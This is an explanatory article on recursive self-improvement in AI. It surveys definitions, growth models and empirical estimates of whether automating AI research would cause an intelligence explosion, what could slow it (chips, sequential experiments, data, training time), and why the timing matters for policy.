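# Recursive self-improvement in AI as a threshold, and how its timing affects political strategy

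## What recursive self-improvement is and why its date matters

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable successors, which then contribute even more to building the next ones. Mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about it since at least the 1960s. It is now a practical matter because the companies developing the most capable AI systems use them in their own research and aim to automate that research entirely.

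Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, write that AI abilities have grown fast for five years, and that anyone who wants to judge the coming risks needs to know whether recursive self-improvement will speed up that growth. The question is more pressing for politicians, because many of them treat the point at which AI can do AI research without people as a deadline, after which laws and treaties would come too late.

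### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Today's frontier models are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. People design the network's layout, the supply of training examples and the training method, but they don't set the weights by hand. A training program sets them by running the network on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the target.

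Work on a new model starts with an idea, such as a researcher's suspicion that a different mix of training data would make the model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to try this, and the team runs it on a small model first because a full-size trial would tie up too many chips. The team then has to guess whether any gain will hold on a large model, which is often hard. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

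The remaining ideas go into one long training run, which can take three months or more, while engineers watch for crashes and fix them. In further training, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as coding problems, software checks the attempts, and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. Staff then test the finished model for useful and dangerous abilities. The company's own researchers often get to use the model before the public does, and it starts to help them develop the next one.

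*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides AI research by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running, find bugs, collect data and look for ways to save computing power. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get the chips. Almost all of this work happens on a computer, so AI could in principle take over any part of it. In practice, AI has taken on the engineering first. According to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude writes most of the company's code and matches skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people remain clearly better at choosing goals.

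The training run itself differs because chips already do the work. A smarter engineer, human or AI, can shorten it only by finding a more efficient method.

### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to "seed AI"

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

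Good's "unquestionably" depends on an assumption that the philosopher David Chalmers made explicit in 2010 and called the proportionality thesis (reprinted in Cunningham 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. It could fail because a better designer also faces a harder design problem, since the easy improvements are gone. If it fails, each machine may still design a better one, but the improvements will get smaller and smaller.

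Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the idea a more technical form. In a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brains doing the learning have stayed about the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. A seed AI's self-improvement would be strong, because its gains would also improve the system that produces them, as if each discovery enlarged the discoverer's brain. He knew of no example of this in nature.

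Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement (RSI) to begin gradually, in stages. At first the AI does no more for its programmers than an ordinary software tool. Later it improves a few of its own components. Then it takes over a significant portion of the work, although the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. After that it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but less well. Anthropic's account of its own work in 2026 resembles the stage at which AI does much of the work and people supply the direction. Yudkowsky also warned that RSI is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

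Yudkowsky's picture of a program that edits its own code is dated, since today one model helps a company build another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in self-improvement as purely structural, meaning that AI development feeds back into AI development, whether or not any single system changes itself.

### A strict and an inclusive definition

Current writers use "recursive self-improvement" in two main ways, and much of the disagreement about whether it has begun comes from mixing them up. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The philosopher Toby Ord uses it far more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), to cover every case from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, whatever the outcome.

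| | Anthropic | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the work that AI does | All of it | Any share |
| What the AI improves | Its successor | Itself, or an entirely new system |
| Pace of progress that follows | Not part of the definition | Explosive, merely faster, or soon fizzling out |
| Position in 2026 | Not reached, and not inevitable | Under way in a partial form |

Both answers in the last row can be correct because they are answers to different questions. Cunningham quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Other researchers would not call present practice recursive self-improvement. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang objects that people still decide which part of the code the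 AI should improve, and that AI is poor at judging its own results.

The inclusive definition is more useful for questions of timing because it distinguishes a gradual process from the point it may reach. "Full" RSI can then refer to what Anthropic describes. The threshold is the point at which AI systems *can* carry out essentially all AI research without people. A company could cross it and still choose to keep people in charge of some decisions.

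### What RSI does not imply

Discussions of RSI often use two other terms, intelligence explosion and superintelligence. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some definitions are looser, such as the one in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), in which AI builds better AI and the result is "exponential growth in AI capabilities". Capabilities that kept doubling once a year would be growing exponentially, even though the pace of doubling never increased. According to the same study, AI researchers disagree about whether such an explosion is possible at all. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine.

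*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the terms in a sequence. RSI is the mechanism, an intelligence explosion is the process it drives, and a "singularity", a word the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized for the moment when old models of the world stop working, is the end state. The sequence is useful, but it makes it look as if each stage causes the next. Good used a different order, with the superhuman machine coming before the explosion. Most current accounts begin with AI that is merely skilled at AI research and treat superintelligence as a possible result.

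RSI can in fact occur without any of the rest.

- *Without full automation.* In 2022 researchers used AI to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, which is one of Ord's examples. Neural networks run largely on matrix multiplication, so a better algorithm can make the next network cheaper to train. People did almost everything else.
- *Without an intelligence explosion.* Suppose that an AI designs a successor 20% better than itself, that the successor manages a gain of 10%, the next one 5%, and so on by halves. The loop never stops, yet the total improvement stays below 50%. Chan and colleagues allow for such fading progress even after full automation, if new ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows.
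- *Without superintelligence.* Suppose that each generation does the same research as the last on half the computing power. A company could run two, then four, then eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips, and progress might speed up a great deal, though no single system would be cleverer than the first. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, since the same researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

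The last case has no sharp boundary, because a few million tireless researchers of ordinary ability might achieve things that no human institution can. Whether to call them collectively superintelligent is partly a choice of words.

### The argument from timing

Political mobilisation is the growth of public concern, organised pressure and official attention that makes governments act. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes one example, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

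A policy window, a term associated with the political scientist John Kingdon, is a limited period in which a measure can pass because attention, a worked-out proposal and political support coincide. These windows open and close for political reasons, such as a scandal fading or an election changing the majority. Chan and colleagues warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close" for a different reason, which is that AI development would move too fast for government action to keep up. This could happen even if a government had all the public support it needed.

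The case for treating the threshold as a deadline joins these political terms to the technical ones. It runs in four steps.

1. The threshold may come within years. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Toner and colleagues note.

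2. Past the threshold, events outrun lawmaking. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so that governments would have to prepare their measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Ord adds that larger jumps from one model to the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do.

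3. Strong measures need political will, meaning the readiness of those in power to adopt and enforce a measure despite its costs, and they need preparation time, which runs from the start of serious political work until the measure is in force. A meaningful pause in frontier development, Anthropic writes, would require well-resourced companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. Rival powers have built such checks before, as with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, but by Anthropic's account the infrastructure and the trust took decades.

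4. The order of two events, the crossing of the threshold and the arrival of sufficient political support, therefore decides which measures are possible. Support that arrives years ahead leaves time to negotiate an agreement and build the means of verifying it. Support that arrives afterwards leaves governments with whatever they have already prepared, and with steps that take effect at once. A single company halting its own work is a step of that kind, though Anthropic expects that it would mostly change which company is in front.

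## How AI that does AI research would speed up AI progress

People worry that events would outrun lawmaking because they expect AI research to go much faster once AI does most of it. A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee this. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet chips improved at a fairly steady rate for decades. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because of how much of the work AI would take over. As AI replaces people on more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the research that produces the next one.

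### Once round the loop

Suppose a company finishes a model that can do the work of a good research engineer. The company can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it gains a large number of engineers at once. The copies try out changes to the training data, the training method and the code that runs the model. Some changes make the next model capable of tasks that used to need a person. Others reduce the computation it needs, so the same chips can run more copies. The company then uses the improved model for its research, and the second round starts with a larger or better workforce than the first.

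The second round may still go more slowly, because the easy improvements run out. One example, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is removing duplicated text from web training data, which a company can do only once. Progress will speed up only if the workforce grows fast enough to make up for this.

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's chips could run enough AI to match at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues use these runs to represent one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives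 the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction.

The estimate applies to AI that matches human experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all the computing power the company uses to run its models, so running all 20 million researchers would take chips away from paying customers. They would not work thousands of times as fast as a few thousand researchers, since many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish. Conversely, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had only a tenth of their researchers.

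The automated workforce would also keep growing without new chips. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and better software accounts for a substantial part of the fall. Chan and colleagues write that if efficiency kept improving at its current pace, the workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

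### Why software gains return before chip gains

AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares three feedback loops and the delay built into each.

| What AI improves | Main delay before the gain returns to AI research |
|---|---|
| Software: algorithms, data and code | About three months to train a new model, and much less to adjust an existing one |
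| Chip technology | Many months to bring a new design into the factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories |

Software improvements feed back into AI research fastest because they work on chips that the company already owns. AI will probably also take over software research first, since AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it, while much of the knowledge behind chipmaking passes from specialist to apprentice at other companies.

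However, the slower loops may be the stronger ones. Forethought gives a roughly 50% chance that progress would accelerate with software alone, 75% with software and chip technology together, and 90% once AI and robots also build the factories. These are rough judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. They rest partly on the history of computing hardware, where each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. If the software loop is too weak, an intelligence explosion could still come later through hardware, and governments would have more warning.

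Money creates another feedback loop. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which the company spends on more chips and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is plainly already happening within single companies. Most calculations leave this loop out and hold the number of chips constant, because the most sudden scenario is one in which software alone is enough.

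### The standard growth model

Ord sets out the equation behind several recent models of recursive self-improvement. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research makes a whole economy more productive:

growth of A = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of technology. In recent work on AI it usually means efficiency, or how much research an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. The "growth of A" is the amount by which A rises per unit of time.
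- **L** is research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1 they make less than twice as much, because they repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists call this "fishing out", as in a pond where the easy fish go first. The higher β is, the more labour each further percentage gain in A requires.

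In this model, progress slows down if the number of human researchers is fixed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises. Jones argued that real economies had grown steadily because better technology had also supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI changes where the labour comes from. If AI does all the research, then L = C · A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Doubling the efficiency of the AI doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. Putting C · A in place of L gives

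growth of A = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Since δ and C stay constant, the outcome depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. The larger workforce adds λ to the exponent, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas subtracts β. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and the percentage growth rate rises as the technology improves. If they are equal, efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. If λ is smaller than β, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

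Ord uses r for the exponent, 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the "returns to research effort", which in this model is λ/β. Both quantities equal 1, their turning point, when λ and β are the same, but otherwise they usually differ. From here on, r means λ/β.

This second r is the number of times the technology doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. At an r of 1.5, doubling the effort makes AI about 2.8 times as efficient. The same chips can then supply 2.8 times as much labour, which is more than the next doubling of effort needs. At an r of 0.7, the gain is only about 1.6-fold, which is too little for the next doubling. Chan and colleagues count only labour as research effort because they want to know what happens when the supply of chips hardly grows. This makes their r lower than it would be if chips and data also increased.

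### A worked example

Suppose λ is 1, β is 2/3, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The exponent is then 4/3, and r is 1.5. The percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(1/3), so it rises by a factor of about 1.26 each time A doubles, and each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start, at its end | Efficiency compared with the start | Pace compared with the start |
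|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4th | 3 months | 17.5 | 16 times | 2.5 times |
| 7th | 1.5 months | 23 | 128 times | 5 times |
| 10th | about 3 weeks | 26 | about 1,000 times | 10 times |

The result depends heavily on β. If β is 1, every doubling takes six months, and all ten take five years. If β is 4/3, the tenth doubling alone takes four years, and all ten take more than 17 years. The first doubling takes six months in all three cases, so we could not tell the cases apart from its length alone.

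In the accelerating case, if one doubling of efficiency takes six months and each later one takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 29 months. Efficiency would then become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. A day before the end, efficiency would be doubling every five hours, although training a frontier model can take three months. Long before that, progress would reach a limit on how efficient AI can be or on how short the generation time (the time it takes to go once round the loop) can get.

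A growth model can be useful even if it must eventually fail, as exponential growth describes a young animal population well until food runs short. Ord argues that an accelerating curve could likewise fit much of the growth in AI efficiency if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point. In the example, progress is already ten times as fast by the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, so the practical question is whether the limits take hold before then.

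### What past research suggests about r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so researchers estimate r from human research. In the model, steady progress requires research effort to grow just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of new ideas, so r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. They measured effort by counting the papers published each year in each field, using the research catalogue OpenAlex. They measured progress using existing estimates of how quickly the computing power needed to reach a given performance had fallen. For language models,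 the computing power needed falls by about two-thirds each year.

Those estimates give only an average rate of progress for each field, not yearly figures. Ho and Whitfill therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and uses the data to narrow it. They chose a wide starting range in which steady exponential growth was the typical outcome. Chan and colleagues report the resulting central estimates of r as 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. Language models have the highest estimate and the only 90% interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

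These estimates slightly favour acceleration, but measuring research effort differently can reverse the result. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing makes up two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the research budget, r is about 0.96. They add that a shortage of chips for experiments could cut all their estimates to a third of their value, which would put them all below 1.

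These estimates of r have errors in both directions. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" in language models, which came from computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. The estimates also measure how cheaply a company can *train* a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends on how cheaply it can *run* one.

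A deeper problem is that Jones built the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in a year. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical work on the existing data would add little. They would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

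### How soon the pace could be ten times faster

Chan and colleagues used the estimates from the three fields to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at the current rate would take about five weeks.

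A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic and trust the ratio λ/β more than either number separately. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the estimate of "about 1.5 years" holds up reasonably well. It would not hold up if r were below 1, and most of the intervals include such values.

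The calculation also overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the limits on chips and data. But it starts from the pace that human researchers achieve now, so its estimate will be too low if that pace jumps when millions of AI researchers join them. Such a jump could matter a great deal even without further acceleration. Ord points out that a one-off tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year.

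### Better researchers or just more of them

In the standard model, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

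A software-driven intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a company gets plenty of AI labour for some tasks, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the AI workforce doesn't grow, and the same chips have to cover all of that work.

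For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. The pooled estimate is that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at frontier companies grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, barely above the turning point of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The r for capability, based on how quickly AI has learned to complete longer tasks, is higher, at 3.45, though its interval also includes values below 1.

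Tadepalli then drew values at random from the plausible range of each input, 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. That figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. More usefully, Tadepalli found that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

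In the model, people always do some share of the research, however small, but an explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough. If this is right, the explosion could start before AI can do essentially all AI research, and a government that waited for that threshold before acting would be late.

### How large the gains must be before the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues apply a similar test to today's AI systems. They ask when AI progress would speed up without any increase in human researchers or computing power, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". This condition is easier to meet than Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, because the acceleration might be slight or brief.

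The loop in their model has three links: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in the one before it. Multiplying the three strengths gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1.

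They put the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second link, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, or about 15% more research effort per point.

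There is almost no direct evidence on the third link, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a more than ninefold gain, so on this evidence the loop was not sustaining itself. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only part of what research requires.

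The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so the latest models may well add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that research productivity rose much more from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 15% is just as uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing faster than was assumed in the calculation, the first link is weaker and each point has to contribute more than 15%.

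Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues go further, concluding from the same work that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the required level. That is plausible given the direction of the trend, but nobody has published a measurement of how much extra research a company gets from each improvement in its models, which would settle the question.

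An acceleration might also be concentrated in some abilities. The loop needs only those that help AI find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect these abilities to take off sooner than others, along with skills such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check answers. AI could then transform those fields within months while improving much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

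## What could slow or stop the feedback loop

The growth calculations so far assume that more AI labour keeps producing more progress. But researchers also need chips for experiments, training data and time for training runs, and the steps AI is bad at can delay a whole project. Any of these could hold progress back even if r is above 1.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers mostly learn whether an idea works by running experiments, and adding a million AI researchers would not add any chips to run them on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training runs of its models.

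Good researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing their experiments carefully and trying ideas on small models first. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this can go, using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). σ is the percentage by which a company increases its chips per researcher when chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. Researchers can replace chips fairly easily when σ is above 1, but when σ is 0 the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs cars and drivers.

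Whitfill and Wu added σ to the standard growth model. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only the usual condition that λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however much labour the company adds. An explosion would then require new ideas to get *easier* to find as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu think this unlikely, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

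To estimate σ, they collected figures on staff, pay, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They analysed the resulting 27 yearly observations in two ways.

- *Raw computing power.* The first version assumes that research needs a certain amount of computation, whatever the size of the frontier models. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so many more of them that wages fell as a share of spending. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion.
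- *Near-frontier experiments.* The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. What matters is then how many experiments of nearly full size a company can afford. These became more expensive relative to researchers, because frontier models grew so quickly, yet they took up a larger share of spending. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra AI labour would then achieve almost nothing without extra chips. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, since they make the experiments and the frontier training run cheaper in the same proportion.

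Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact ratio matters little if it stayed constant, but if it changed, they warn, the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". The first estimate fell from above 1 (2.58) to below it (0.89) when they calculated chip prices differently. Both later joined Cunningham's team, whose paper describes their findings as inconclusive.

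How far σ is below 1 also matters. Suppose labour and chips start with equal weight in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. If σ is 0.9, a thousand times as much labour produces about 17 times as much research effort, and the ceiling is about 500 times the starting level. Growth would eventually stop accelerating in both cases, but in the second a government could face a much larger increase in research effort first.

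The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they might get better at it. But some of the most important improvements hardly show up in small models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings relatively small gains unless a company trains with a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

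That pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies kept building larger models, so they had reason to look for ideas that work in large models. With a fixed supply of chips, AI researchers might look for different ones. But to change the second result, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as research went on, not just improve once.

If chips turn out to be the limit, AI progress will follow the supply of chips and data centres, which politics already affects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Feedback loops that run through hardware could still produce an acceleration, though more slowly. Forethought gives a roughly 65% chance that improvements in chip technology alone would be enough to produce it,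 and an 80% chance for the expansion of chip production.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. People still need ten days to do the rest, so research goes at most ten times as fast. Making the AI better at the tasks it already does won't shorten the project further; it would have to take over some of the remaining work. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, applies similar reasoning to research in general, from cancer drugs to software. In his model, the gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold up the work.

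The limit rises if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, as it does in Tadepalli's model. If people do 10% of the original work this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the maximum speed-up goes from 10 times to 20 times to 40 times.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out what this means for an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips speed up software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't change this conclusion if automation advances fast enough. In one simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, with software research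 fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the model reaches a mathematical singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

This shows that an explosion could happen despite hard tasks, though such tasks could still stop one. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much they would slow the rest. They also note that the result covers software and hardware together. An explosion from software alone would not benefit from better and more plentiful chips.

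Cunningham and colleagues describe how uneven automation could produce a "growth spurt" that stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the maximum possible speed, research can at most double its speed.

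AI will probably help most where it can check results with little compute, such as in making a finished model run faster. It may help less with designing new kinds of network, because testing a new design takes a lot of compute. A company could therefore see very large gains for several months and then find that the remaining problems are the ones its AI is worst at.

### Research that has to happen in order

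Even AI that could do every task might not be able to do them all at once. If an experiment depends on the result of the one before, adding researchers won't let it start earlier. A line of research with 100 such steps, each taking at least a day, needs at least 100 days, whether a thousand AI researchers work on it or a billion.

The standard growth model allows for duplicated effort but not for a maximum speed of progress. With a λ of 0.5, for instance, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and adding more researchers always speeds it up further. Chan and colleagues doubt that such models hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, citing *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) by the economist Phil Trammell. They argue that real progress must have a maximum speed because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can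 only run so fast.

AI systems doing research could think faster than people and explore many lines of research in parallel. Neither would help much if most of the time goes to waiting for experiments that must run one after another. Nobody has measured how much of AI research consists of such sequences, so it is unclear whether the maximum pace is five times today's or five hundred times.

### Data and feedback from the real world

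AI systems have learned mostly from text on the internet and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues warn that after 2028 internet data will probably grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

In programming and mathematics, companies get round this by letting each model learn from its own computer-checked attempts at problems. This produces new training data as long as the company can supply suitable problems and computing power. Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, since an AI agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improves.

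Biology is different because experiments often have to be done on living things. Cells take days to grow, measurements are noisy, and drug trials take years. AI could propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for the trials to learn which ones work.

Ord makes the related point that progress may level off in fields where there is no clear way to score an answer, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't guarantee that an AI trained by today's methods would outperform people at everything.

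How much a shortage of data would slow AI research itself depends on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's argument that most algorithmic progress has been progress in data. If so, some gains, such as better filtering of internet text, can happen only once, but others may continue because AI could help build new practice problems for training. They also cite an earlier study which found that most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the data they had, in which case a shortage would matter less. Data therefore looks like a weaker limit on the feedback loop than on what the resulting AI could do in medicine or biology.

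### The time each generation takes

A frontier training run can take three months or more, and the more capable successor can't contribute to research until the run ends. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies this delay as the main limit on the feedback loop once research becomes very fast. If AI researchers need only a day to find the next set of improvements, they will spend nearly all their time waiting for the new model.

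Companies could shorten the wait by continuing to improve an existing model through further training and better tools, which is much quicker than training a new one, or by using more efficient training methods to reach the same level of ability sooner. However, a company that uses all of an efficiency gain to finish sooner ends up with a model no more capable than it would have had otherwise. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either approach could shorten the wait.

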